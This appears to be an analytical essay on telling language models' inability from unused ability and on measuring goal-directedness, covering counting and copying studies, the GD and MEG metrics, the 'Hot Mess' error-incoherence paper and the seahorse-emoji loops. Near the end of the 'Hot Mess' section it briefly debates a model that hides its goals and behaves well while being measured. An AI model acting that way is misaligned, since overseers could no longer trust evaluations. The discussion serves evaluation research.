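The simplest way to look for an unused ability is to change the wording or layout of the question. Venkatesh used five wordings to ask Llama-3.2-3B to count ten apples. The model answered 10 to two of them, 8 to two others and 14 to the original. The two right answers don't establish that it can count ten apples, because a model with a habit of answering 10 would also get them right, just as Llama-3.2-1B's habitual 8 is right for a list of eight. A new wording shows ability only if it gets right answers for lists of many different lengths.

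A new layout can also make the task easier. If commas help the model keep its place, its success shows that it can count items separated by commas, but it may still be unable to count items without them.

If a model that failed a task succeeds on new cases after seeing a demonstration, it may have misunderstood the original request. If it still fails, misunderstanding is less likely to be the cause, but the model may lack the ability or something may be blocking it. The new cases must differ enough from the demonstration that the model can't succeed by copying it, as GPT-2's few right answers on the alphabet task show.

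A model that succeeds in reasoning mode can do the task in written steps, but it may not be able to answer at once. Failure in this mode is stronger evidence of inability when the steps are easy to write down. Reasoning has mixed effects on counting identical items. Among the six open-weight models that Dai and Fan examined internally, it raised counting capacity by 64% in one and 113% in another, left it unchanged in two, and lowered it by 40% in one.

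Fine-tuning can bring out an ability or create a new one. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned their models to copy repetitive strings on at most about 400 million tokens, compared with 7 to 100 billion in pretraining. If judged only by the amount of data, these models would meet the Codex criterion for already having been able to copy such strings. But the standard RoPE models mostly failed on strings twice as long as those they had practised, so fine-tuning seems more likely to have taught them a narrow skill than to have brought out a general one. Qwen3-8B, an existing open model, still made copying errors after the same fine-tuning.

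A design proposed in the discussion of *Call for research on evaluating alignment* avoids training on the task in question. Researchers fine-tune a model on one task that requires knowledge of another. If the model gets better at the first task but no better at the second when asked to do it directly, it has knowledge that it does not use on request. For example, they could train a model to give the total price of a row of identical items at $3 each, then ask how many items there are. However, the training may leave the model able to do only the new task.

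Internal edits provide the best evidence when they contain no information about the right answer, because otherwise the researchers may be supplying it. Ait Hou and colleagues shifted the internal vectors of Gemma 2 27B and corrected up to 28% of the failures they targeted. But accuracy fell from 100% to 35% on lists that the model had originally counted correctly. The edit therefore more likely pushed the model towards certain numbers than helped it use a count it already had.

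If an edit inside a network fails to change the model's answer, the edit may have been in the wrong place. The failure is more informative when the same edit works under other conditions. Dai and Fan could shift the answer in three of their six models by changing the running count inside the network. Beyond the models' counting capacity, the same edit had almost no effect, moving the answer by at most 0.1 for each item added to or removed from the running count.

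The table shows these interventions applied to four kinds of failure. The last column is an overall judgement, not a finding of the studies. A dash means there is no clear result.

| Failure | New wording or format | Demonstration | Written reasoning | Fine-tuning | Internal edits | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying repetitive strings | – | – | – | Works at practised lengths, mostly fails beyond | – | Inability at greater lengths |
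| Counting past capacity | Other symbols help or hurt; no better wording found | – | No typical gain | – | Almost no effect | Mostly inability |
| Correct counts not delivered | Helps some models | – | Listing the items first nearly solves it in some models | Helps in one model | Corrects some answers, spoils others | Partly unused ability |
| Memorised phrases | Helps on altered puzzles | Helps somewhat | Helps some models | – | – | Mostly unused ability |

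The case for unused ability is strongest when models fail on memorised phrases, such as those McKenzie and colleagues tested, because the model only has to choose the word given in the prompt over the familiar one.

Whether a counting failure shows inability depends on how we define the ability. In Dai and Fan's tests, GPT-4.1 could count up to 55 a's and up to 101 b's, so it can't reliably count 80 a's, although it can count 80 b's.

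### When a factor is auxiliary

In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue that a wrong answer does not by itself show a lack of competence. They define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a task's standard under ideal conditions. A competent system can still fail because of auxiliary factors, just as an interruption can make a good cashier announce the wrong total. Millière and Rathkopf add that researchers rarely make this allowance for language models but are quick to question whether a model's successes reflect real competence.

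One kind of auxiliary factor is an extra demand from the test itself. Hu and Frank tested whether models are sensitive to grammar by comparing the probabilities the models gave to "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". Models often did better on this test than when asked which sentence was better English, because that question also requires an explicit judgement about grammar.

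Unequal preparation can have a similar effect. In one study, people did better than models at matching subjects with verbs across nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher gave models a few examples, the models did as well as people or better.

A model may also fail because it has too little computation available. One experimental model can refine its internal state for a chosen number of steps before it answers. In one question, someone making lamps from glow sticks and jars needed larger jars, and the model had to say whether the glow sticks or the jars were too big. It favoured "jars" after a few steps but the right answer, "glow sticks", after more.

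The third kind of factor is interference between processes in the network. Small transformers learned a general method for modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, but they kept making errors on new sums until further training removed the answers they had memorised earlier.

These examples show that a single failure is weak evidence of inability. But the argument needs limits, because almost any failure could be blamed on imperfect conditions. Millière and Rathkopf offer two criteria for identifying an auxiliary factor. The first is whether the factor is conceptually independent of the ability being tested, as making explicit judgements about sentences is independent of sensitivity to grammar. The second is whether the failure comes from parts of the system other than those that produce its successes.

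Whether a factor is conceptually independent of the ability being tested depends on what the test is meant to measure. Models did worse on letter analogies when researchers scrambled the alphabet. Webb and colleagues replied that these puzzles require counting letter positions, which models do poorly without a program or careful written reasoning. Counting is auxiliary in a test of analogy, but not in a test meant to measure counting.

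Researchers can check such a claim by giving the model what it is thought to lack. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, defines three success rates for a task. Natural capability is the rate with no prerequisites supplied, intrinsic capability is the rate with correct prerequisites supplied, and resilience capability is the rate with false ones. If a model solved the scrambled analogies only when the prompt gave every letter's position, its natural capability would be low and its intrinsic capability high, and counting would probably have been the obstacle.

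Dai and Fan report a similar comparison. When Gemma 4 26B had to track objects through a series of swaps, it began to fail at three. It could still report the last swap and answer from a set of locations given in the prompt, so it could read the text and report a location. Its problem was keeping the locations up to date, which is the ability the test measures, so the failure was not due to an auxiliary factor.

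By the same reasoning, the choice of letter is auxiliary in a counting test, since counting a's and counting b's are the same task. GPT-4.1's failure on 80 a's therefore does not show that it can't count to 80. But the lack of landmarks in a row of identical letters is not auxiliary, because keeping one's place is part of counting.

The two ways of identifying an auxiliary factor can disagree about learned priors. Remembering a proverb is conceptually separate from following an instruction, which makes the pull of "fonder" look auxiliary. But expectations about likely text are also among the parts of a model that produce its successes, as when GPT-4 recovered the right word from wrongly decoded letters. Memo Trap also measures whether a model can follow an instruction that goes against a familiar phrase, which includes resisting the phrase. The table's judgement of "mostly unused ability"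 refers to writing the requested ending, and a model could be able to do that without reliably resisting the proverb.

The ideal conditions must also leave the model unchanged. Wen and colleagues' row-and-column encoding lets models copy much longer strings, but the researchers had to pretrain new models to use it, so their success does not show that models with ordinary RoPE have a hidden ability to copy such strings.

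Millière and Rathkopf add that a model's method counts as competence if it works generally, even if it doesn't resemble a human's. A table of memorised sums would not meet this standard. Neither does copying by context, which works on random text but breaks down on repetitive strings. A model that relies on it is competent at copying only some strings, and the same method produces both its successes and its errors.

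To show that interference is hiding an ability, researchers have to remove the interference and get the right answers back. In modular addition, the models' answers improved once the memorised ones were gone. The experiment with Llama-3.2-1B and the ten apples did not recover the right answer, so it gives no reason to think that the late block was hiding an ability to count them.

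## Measuring goal-directedness when ability is limited

Goal-directedness is how fully a system uses its abilities to reach a given goal. A task score alone is a poor measure of it, because a model that copies half of a set of strings correctly may be at the limit of its ability or may be able to copy nearly all of them. High scores are ambiguous too, because a strong model can do well on an easy task while using only part of its ability.

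Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare what a model achieves with what its abilities would allow. The Codex criterion gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether a model could have done better, whereas their formula gives a degree:

GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_able − R_random).

R_actual is the model's average return, or score, on the task. R_random is the average return from random actions, and R_able is the best average return possible with the model's measured abilities. A GD of 1 means the model made full use of its abilities, and 0 means it did only as well as chance. A negative value means it did worse than chance, and a value above 1 means the researchers underestimated its abilities.

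Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average, and a model that fully used its ability to measure blocks would reach 18 cm. If its towers average 16.5 cm, its goal-directedness is (16.5 − 15) / (18 − 15) = 0.5. If another model measures so badly that 16.5 cm is the best it can do, it scores 1 for the same towers.

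### Towers of blocks

Everitt and colleagues gave models three, four or five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. A model could measure a block any number of times, but each reading contained a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. The researchers told the models that repeated measurements would give a better estimate. The models had four main tasks.

| Task | What the model had to do | Abilities tested separately |
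|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest tower of two | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Thinking of arrangements, working out their heights, choosing the best |
| Plan and execute | Find such a division and build it despite disruptions | The same three, and building a given arrangement |
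| Combined | Do all of this without knowing the heights | All of the above |

There were two kinds of disruption. The software had a 20% chance of replacing the model's action with a random one, and the same chance of adding a passage from Wikipedia to its reply.

To estimate R_able for information gathering, the team first asked each model to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. Each simulation then added a recorded error to the true height of every block in a set and picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. The average true height of these pairs over 10,000 simulations is what the model could have achieved if it had estimated every block as well as it estimated one.

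The team tested eight models in March and April 2025: three Gemini models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It also tried reasoning models, but they often made up the software's replies instead of waiting for them, which made systematic testing difficult.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest goal-directedness scores, though they seemed to fall slightly short of 1 on information gathering and the combined task. On the plan-and-execute task, they built imperfect towers but scored close to 1 because they did nearly as well as their separate abilities allowed. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o could build a given arrangement almost perfectly but did no better than the other models on the whole task, so they scored lower.

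Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably measure each several times. It then built its towers without doing so, and they were not the best possible.

The length of the conversation might have caused the decline. To check this, the team led the Gemini models through the subtasks one by one in a single conversation at least as long as the original. The models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task themselves, so length does not fully explain the decline. Gemini 1.5 Flash was a partial exception.

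Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when its instructions told it to "really go for it" and worse ones when they said its answer didn't matter. Since the encouragement contained no information about the blocks, the improvement suggests that the model had not been using all of its ability. Even with encouragement, it performed well below its estimated ability.

The forum post *GDM paper* objects that the scores are already close to the maximum, with Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 above 95% and GPT-4 above 70%. Comparing newer models would require tasks on which they use less of their ability. It also points out that the method works only for tasks that divide cleanly into parts. On the second point, Everitt and colleagues reply that goal-directedness seems to be a stable trait, because the models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. But all four tasks involve stacking blocks, so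 they are limited evidence for a general trait.

The method also assumes that models use their abilities more fully on the small subtasks. If a model underuses them there too, R_able will be too low and its goal-directedness will look too high. The score also measures only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short, and taking fewer measurements would serve that aim.

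### When a loop looks like persistence

Psychologists sometimes assess motivation by how long a person continues when each further effort adds less. Everitt and colleagues used a similar measure, the number of readings a model takes when its only task is to estimate one block's height. They warn that a language model can get stuck repeating the same measuring command, which makes it look persistent. The weaker models sometimes did this, so the team reported the median number of readings instead of the mean.

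Similarly, if a user asks for "apple" 200 times and the model writes it 400 times, the extra words aren't evidence that the model is unusually committed to the task.

In another test, a tower of up to 15 blocks collapsed during construction, and the model could rebuild it or give up. Rebuilding takes a series of different commands, so a model stuck in a simple loop is less likely to be mistaken for a persistent one. The models ranked in the same order as on the main tasks, except for the Gemini models.

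### Counting past the limit

The formula also applies to counting if an exact count earns 1 and any other answer earns 0. Suppose a row of a's can have any length from 1 to 200, so a random guess is right 0.5% of the time. A model counts 50 items correctly in 98% of trials when that is its only task, but in only 49% when it also has to work out what the items cost. Its goal-directedness is then (0.49 − 0.005) / (0.98 − 0.005), or about 0.5. The 98% result shows that the model can count rows of this length, so its errors on the combined task need another explanation.

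Suppose the row has 190 items, far beyond the model's counting capacity. If its abilities give it no advantage over guessing, R_able equals R_random, so the denominator is zero and the score is undefined. If a slight advantage remains, say an R_able of 1% and an R_random of 0.5%, the score depends almost entirely on luck. In 100 trials, no correct answers would give −1, one would give 1, and two would give 3. A model doing its best and a model ignoring the row would produce much the same results, so failure at this length is not evidence about goal-directedness.

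The denominator is still nonzero just past a model's capacity, but accuracy falls so quickly from there that the score soon becomes useless.

Measured goal-directedness also depends on how the return is defined. On rows beyond its capacity, Gemini 3.7 Flash rarely gave the exact count but usually got the last digit right. If the return depends only on the last digit, R_random is 0.1 and R_actual is about 0.88. R_able is about 0.97, based on the tests in which Dai and Fan asked for the last digit alone. This gives a goal-directedness of roughly 0.89, though the estimate is imprecise because those tests included shorter rows. By this measure the model used most of its ability, even though almost all of the same answers were wrong as exact counts.

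A model can score low on a task within its capacity for reasons other than unused ability. Claude Sonnet 5 could count about 95 items when counting was its only task, but only about 64 when it also had to follow a chain of words. With 80 items, it would usually succeed at counting alone and fail when it had to do both, so the formula would give it a low score. But the model may be unable to count that many items while following the chain. The extra length is unlikely to be the main cause of the drop, because adding text of similar length reduced the model's capacity by at most about 10%.

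Dai and Fan asked Claude Sonnet 5 to count while applying a rule to a grid. They set the grid questions at 60% of the load the model could handle when it did that task alone. The model kept 89% of its counting capacity but answered only 65% of the grid questions correctly.

Limited ability is a less likely explanation for the failures in the block experiments. Gemini 1.5 Pro only had to write the measuring command again, and it had noted that it probably should. A model that has lost its place in a row of a's can't recover as easily. Encouraging models to count carefully would be a simple further test, which Dai and Fan's prompt variations did not include.

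### Predicting behaviour from a goal

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define goal-directedness without reference to ability. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming it has a goal than by assuming it chooses at random.

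Imagine a mouse with cheese to its left or right. The mouse can smell where the cheese is and goes towards it 80% of the time. To predict an imperfect cheese-seeker, the measure takes the most random behaviour that achieves a given level of success. For a single choice, this behaviour gives each action a probability proportional to exp(βU), where U is the action's expected utility and β is how strongly utility guides the choice. If cheese is worth 1 and no cheese −1, setting β to ln 2 gives the right probability of 0.8. The score is the average log-probability of the mouse's choices under this prediction, minus their log-probability under random choice:

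MEG = (0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores ln 2 (about 0.69), the maximum for a choice between two actions. A mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the same score, because its choices are just as predictable from the cheese's position.

MEG is hard to apply to tasks whose only outcome is text. MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model against its own output would reveal little, because any fully consistent behaviour is optimal for some goal defined over the system's own actions. For example, a model that always writes "apple" 250 times when asked for 200 counts as perfectly directed towards writing it 250 times. Researchers can avoid this problem by fixing the goal in advance, for example as writing the word exactly as many times as requested.

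Even then, the score depends on ability. With 100 possible answers, a model that always counts correctly scores ln 100, or about 4.6, while one that is right no more often than chance scores 0, however goal-directed it is. Everitt, who also worked on MEG, and colleagues later criticised such measures for failing to separate goal-directedness from ability. MacDermott and colleagues themselves describe MEG as a measure of evidence for goal-directedness and note that a low score does not imply little goal-directedness.

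### Goals beyond reach

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They challenge MEG with variations on the mouse example. In one, there is no cheese, so wandering at random is as good a strategy as any. They conclude that, unless the definition is qualified, any agent is goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence. In another, a stone, which cannot move, replaces the mouse. In a third, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes.

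MacDermott and colleagues proved that MEG is zero when a system's actions cannot affect the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this may resolve the case of the stone, but they object that zero is also the highest possible score in such a case, so all behaviours count as equally directed towards the goal. That is true, but a score of zero means there is no evidence of a goal, so it does not imply that the stone seeks cheese.

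They think the black hole may still cause trouble, depending on how one models it. But if every move has the same utility, the most random behaviour that achieves this utility is to choose uniformly at random. The goal then predicts behaviour no better than chance, so MEG is again zero.

The argument therefore fails as a formal objection to MEG, but it points to an ambiguity, because a mouse that ignores cheese within its reach can also score zero. Under the formula from Everitt and colleagues, that mouse scores 0, whereas the stone has no score because its denominator is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard grant that taking ability into account could in theory solve the problem. Like the stone, a model asked to count far past its capacity has no score, and the solution works only if researchers treat that score as missing, not zero.

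Another objection is that the same behaviour can fit several goals, some narrower than others. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. A trivially specified task settles which outcome to measure, but not which goal the model is pursuing. A model that copies a string exactly might be aiming for an accurate copy or for whatever the user would approve of, and its output would be the same. This isn't a problem for measuring how well a model uses its abilities for a stated goal, but it is a problem for discovering the model's own goals.

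Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that MEG models a single agent. If two mice race for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculation can grow exponentially with the number of options. Neither MEG nor the block experiments resolve this objection, but it has little bearing on a model copying a string, because no other agent is involved.

More generally, they conclude that such measures describe how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. This is a fair description of MEG, which rests on Dennett's view, but it is a weaker objection to the formula based on ability. Researchers have to choose the task and divide it into parts, but it is then a matter of fact whether a model does worse on the whole task than its results on the parts predict.

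### Looking inside the agent

Researchers can also look for goals in a model's internal activity instead of judging by its behaviour. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, fine-tuned versions of LLaMA-2 with feedback on every token or on only a few. They think sparse feedback is more likely to produce far-sighted behaviour. A classifier trained on the models' internal activity could distinguish the two kinds of training, even in models fine-tuned on a different set of mathematics problems. But the classifier detects how a model was trained, and the connection between that training and goals is an assumption.

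Rajcic and Søgaard object that different networks can pursue the same goal in very different ways internally. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and their classifiers could not tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. This is a reason not to expect a universal sign of a goal, but it doesn't refute Xu and Rivera's result, because Xu and Rivera's classifier read the networks' activity, not their weights.

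In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) state the goal in the prompt, so they don't have to find it inside the network. They instead try to decode how the model represents its surroundings. Their agent, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, had to move one step at a time to a goal square in grids from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 cells. The prompt showed the whole grid, with one token per cell.

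The agent chose the best move less often in larger grids and in grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. The agent reliably fetched a key when it needed one to open a door. When the team removed the door and left the key, the agent still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards it. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, a learned prior was competing with the stated goal, as when a familiar proverb competes with an instruction.

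The team had also tried hiding parts of the grid. Both GPT-OSS-20B and the stronger GPT-5.1 Thinking then retraced their steps needlessly and walked towards known dead ends. The researchers could not easily tell whether the models lacked ability or goal-directedness, so they kept the whole grid visible in the main study.

Arghal and colleagues also checked whether the remaining errors made sense from the agent's point of view. They trained a probe, a small neural network, to decode a map of the grid from the model's vectors before the model began to reason. The probe identified about 70% of the cells correctly, and even in the largest grids it placed the agent and the goal within two cells of their true positions on average. A linear probe did much worse. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were suboptimal in the real grid were optimal on the decoded map. The researchers conclude that many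 of the errors came from an inaccurate picture of the grid and not from a lack of goal-directedness.

This approach addresses the problem of ability more directly than a task score does, but the evidence is weaker than it appears from the figure. The agent has only four possible moves, and more than one is often optimal, so some errors will look optimal on an inaccurate map by chance. The real grid also predicted the agent's behaviour better than the decoded map did, with 86.9% of moves optimal in the real grid and 82.5% on the map, averaged over the five grid sizes. The team attributes this gap to reducing a blurred position to a single cell. When the team allowed several possible positions, the map matched the agent's moves better than the real grid did, but more moves also counted as optimal.

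The team also has not shown that the agent uses the decoded map. Editing a single layer at the tokens where the probe read the map did not change the agent's moves. Edits had an effect only when they covered all layers at once, at the grid tokens or just before the action.

A probe can often read the right count from a model's last layer, but editing that count at the end of the prompt hardly ever changed the answer. If the model did believe that count, its wrong answers would look like a failure to act on its belief, unlike the many errors in the grid that fit the decoded map. The running count at the items themselves did affect some models' answers, so it is a better candidate for what those models act on. Researchers could check whether those models' wrong answers agree with it.

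## What patterns of error show about a model's goals

When GPT-4 decoded "chanted" as "changed", it wrote the more probable word instead of the right one. If a model makes many errors like this, it might seem that its goal is to predict text rather than to decode the message.

There is a reasonable case that a language model's goal is to predict the next token. The sole purpose of pretraining is to make the network better at this. McCoy and colleagues started from that purpose and correctly predicted many of the errors models would make. If we can attribute a goal to a system whenever doing so helps us predict its behaviour, next-token prediction seems to qualify as one. Some evidence from inside the models fits as well. *interpreting GPT*, the blog post that introduced the logit lens, speculates that GPT models turn their input into a guess at the output almost immediately and then refine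 that guess.

But a training process can select for one thing and produce a system that pursues another. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, yet few people organise their lives around leaving many descendants. They want food, comfort and company, and many use contraception. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares uses this comparison to argue that an AI need not pursue the target its developers trained it on.

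A model in ordinary use also has no prediction error to reduce. During training, the error was the gap between the model's prediction and the next token of an existing text. When an assistant writes a new answer, no such text exists. A network could therefore be an excellent predictor without doing anything to make the text it writes more predictable.

Suppose a reply can begin with "Well" (probability 60%) or "No" (40%). The most likely continuation has a probability of 20% after "Well" and 90% after "No". The most probable complete reply therefore begins with "No", at 0.4 × 0.9 = 36%, compared with 0.6 × 0.2 = 12% for the most probable reply that begins with "Well". A system whose goal was to produce probable text would start with "No". A network that has only learned to estimate the next word assigns 60% to "Well" and 40% to "No", and under greedy decoding the software picks "Well".

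A system that pursued probable text would also choose predictable subjects. Given a free choice, it could write the alphabet over and over, which assistants don't usually do. Models do sometimes get stuck repeating a sentence. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) describes how each repetition makes the next one more probable, so a model can get stuck without looking ahead.

A model that is trying to get the answer right can also make errors that favour probable text. Someone reading a smudged letter may read "changed" where the writer put "chanted", even though choosing the more likely word usually helps them read correctly. Similarly, GPT-4's expectations often led it to the right word after it had decoded some letters wrongly. This doesn't explain the errors in Memo Trap, where the prompt names the required word and the model doesn't have to guess it. But a strong habit can explain those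 errors, and a habit is not a goal unless the model would also take steps to satisfy it.

Post-training makes the inference harder because it selects for things other than prediction, such as following instructions and, in reasoning models, giving correct final answers. OpenAI's o1 still did much worse when the right answer was improbable, which may reflect a goal kept from pretraining or only a habit. To show that a model pursues prediction, researchers would have to find it giving up something, such as a correct answer it could easily have written, to make the text that follows more predictable.

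### When one question gets several wrong answers

A model that competently pursued the wrong goal would tend to fail in the same way each time, while a model with no stable goal would fail in different ways. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this idea into a measurement. They put the same question to a model many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

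Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right answer. Variance is the average squared distance between the individual answers and their average. Error incoherence is the variance divided by the error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

Suppose a list contains ten apples and a model counts them four times. The table shows three possible sets of answers.

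| Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 8, 8, 8, 12 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 6, 14, 8, 12 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

Replacing one 8 with a 12 leaves the total error at 4 but raises the error incoherence from 0 to 0.75. The answers in the bottom row average to the correct value, although each one is wrong.

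For multiple-choice questions, which have no average answer in this sense, the team compared the probabilities that a model gave to the options. Bias here means a tendency to favour a particular wrong option, and variance means switching between options.

The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models in the summer of 2025, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included fixing real software and answering questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected.

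Across these tasks, errors were more incoherent when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer reasoning usually goes with harder questions, so the team also compared attempts at the same question. Errors were clearly more incoherent in attempts with more reasoning than the median than in shorter ones, although accuracy was similar. Setting the models to reason more had a smaller, opposite effect, slightly reducing error incoherence in every model except Claude Sonnet 4.

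As the Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their errors became more consistent on easy general-knowledge questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

In an artificial task, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger transformers had less bias and less variance, but bias fell much faster with size. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the right target sooner than they learned to move towards it reliably.

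Averaging several answers reduces the variance without changing the bias. For the answers 8, 8, 8 and 12, averaging three independent attempts at a time would cut the expected variance from 3 to 1 and the error incoherence from 0.75 to 0.5. Averaging is easy for a count but often impossible for an agent that has already sent an email or deleted a file.

In a blog post about the work, Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like a model consistently pursuing a goal that nobody trained it to have. They therefore give more weight to the danger that developers will reward the wrong thing in training and get a model that reliably pursues it.

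### Why consistency does not reveal a goal

A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too low has an error incoherence of 0, but its error doesn't come from a goal. A model's constant wrong count can likewise come from a faulty component, such as the late MLP block that helped push Llama-3.2-1B towards 8.

The way researchers run a model can also make its errors look consistent. Under greedy decoding the variance is zero, so any wrong answer counts as fully coherent. Random sampling can raise the same network's error incoherence without changing what it has learned. Hägele and colleagues sampled the models' answers, and on the two multiple-choice question sets they also varied the solved examples in the prompt.

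The blogger RobertM makes a related objection in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026). Bias from a lack of ability differs from bias from an inclination, and the smaller networks in the artificial task lacked the ability. By the "Hot Mess" paper's definition, a broken model that always gives the same answer is perfectly coherent. A very capable model could also score as highly incoherent even if it hardly ever erred. With a bias of 0.000001 and a variance of 0.001, its error incoherence would be almost 1.

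Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who worked on the study, accepts the point about the broken model but replies that the measure describes the makeup of a model's errors, not their number. He would still prefer a model whose remaining errors were mostly variance, because any unwanted goal would then vary between copies of the model and over time. He makes an exception for models that developers have directly trained to pursue a bad goal.

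Sohl-Dickstein also apologised for parts of the blog post, which the team then revised. The abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* on the ICLR conference website uses "incoherence", while the revised paper uses "error-incoherence", which is less likely to suggest confused thinking in general.

The two also disagree about a model that deliberately hides its goals. Sohl-Dickstein expects measurements of such a model to show bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome that people don't want. RobertM answers that it would behave well while researchers were measuring it. RobertM's point is decisive here, because a test can only detect a goal that the model pursues during the test.

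A commenter on RobertM's post points out that good strategy sometimes requires randomness. A skilled rock-paper-scissors player varies their moves and is no less determined to win. This matters for games and negotiations but hardly for tasks that are trivial to specify, because a model whose goal is to give the right total gains nothing from varying its answer.

*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for why answers vary more with longer reasoning. For many questions, a short argument can make only one or two answers look plausible, while a long argument can support several. The extra variance would then come from the questions rather than the models. Comparing attempts at the same question does not rule this out, because one question can have few plausible short arguments and many plausible long ones.

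Counting would be a cleaner test, since no correct argument supports a wrong total. If longer reasoning still led to more varied totals, the cause would have to be how models carry out the steps. Hägele and colleagues did not include a counting task.

Inconsistent errors can also have several causes. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* separates models that lose track of relevant information, models that never look for it, and models that have it but choose badly. The post suggests repeating the information just before the decision. If the error disappears, the model had probably lost track of the information. The post gives no results, and repetition would not fix every case of losing track. Repeating the instruction would not help a model that loses its place in a row of identical letters, because the instruction does not include the model's position in the row.

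When a model's errors are inconsistent, that is some evidence that it isn't competently pursuing one wrong answer. It is weak evidence that the model has no goal, because a poor darts player can aim at the same spot every time and still miss in all directions.

### Persistence and the seahorse emoji

Soares proposes a behavioural test for wanting: an AI wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many different starting points and despite many obstacles. The test does not measure feelings. Soares argues that models' trouble with long projects and their apparent lack of desires are more or less the same fact, because finishing a long project requires returning to the same target after each setback.

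*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) analysed 22 models that each attempted 108 tasks with software tools, usually three times. In 515 of 2,286 combinations of model and task, the model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. Lee also identified the tools that most successful runs used for each task. After a model called a tool outside this set, its next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside the set than after a call within it.

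Here one detour made another more likely, whereas an agent that kept returning to its target should tend to recover from a detour. The evidence is not conclusive, because using an unusual tool can be a sensible response to a problem, and some runs may have had more problems than others.

A model can also keep trying without succeeding. In 2025, users noticed that asking ChatGPT or Claude for a seahorse emoji could set off a long series of failed attempts. Unicode, the standard that defines the characters on phones and computers, has no seahorse emoji. According to Emojipedia's *The Seahorse Emoji WAS Real (But Not the One You Remember)* (2026), a seahorse emoji different from the one people remember once existed, but Unicode never approved it.

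Futurism's *In Its Confusion* quotes Claude Sonnet 4 offering a unicorn and then a wave, correcting itself each time, before insisting that the seahorse emoji definitely exists. *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji*, from heise online, reports similar wavering from GPT-5. This is a vivid example of a model that keeps trying, although the task is not trivially specified, since it requires knowing which emoji exist.

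Theia Vogel's *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* (2025) investigated the behaviour with the logit lens. The main finding, as summarised in Spicker's *The Model Has No Seahorse* (2026), is that the network's late layers build a vector that combines the ideas of "seahorse" and "emoji". For an emoji that exists, such a vector would closely match the emoji's own token.

The output step scores every token by how well it matches the vector, but there is no token for a seahorse emoji. Science Surf's *Is there a seahorse emoji?* (2025) explains that the software then picks the closest token available, such as a fish. The model receives its own wrong emoji as input for the next step, and a correction becomes a likely continuation.

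Spicker describes the model as trying very hard, which seems partly right. The model represents a target, and when its output doesn't match, it rejects the output and tries again, sometimes with a different emoji. This looks like a system returning to its target after a setback.

The retries could also come from a pattern in the training text. Know Your Meme's *Asking AI if There's a Seahorse Emoji* quotes a user named van der Meulen, who points out that training data often contains a statement followed by a correction. Each new "the seahorse emoji is" would then lead the network to build the same vector again, even if it kept no goal between attempts.

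At least one transcript on the website seahorse-bench favours this explanation. In it, a model offered the same dolphin several times while writing that it was repeating itself and stuck. A system trying to produce a seahorse could have changed its method, for example by describing the animal or drawing it with punctuation marks.

Another model, Kimi K2, offered a unicorn emoji and then the same horse emoji three times before it stated that no official seahorse emoji exists. That statement is better evidence that the model was trying to answer correctly than the retries are that it was trying to print a seahorse.

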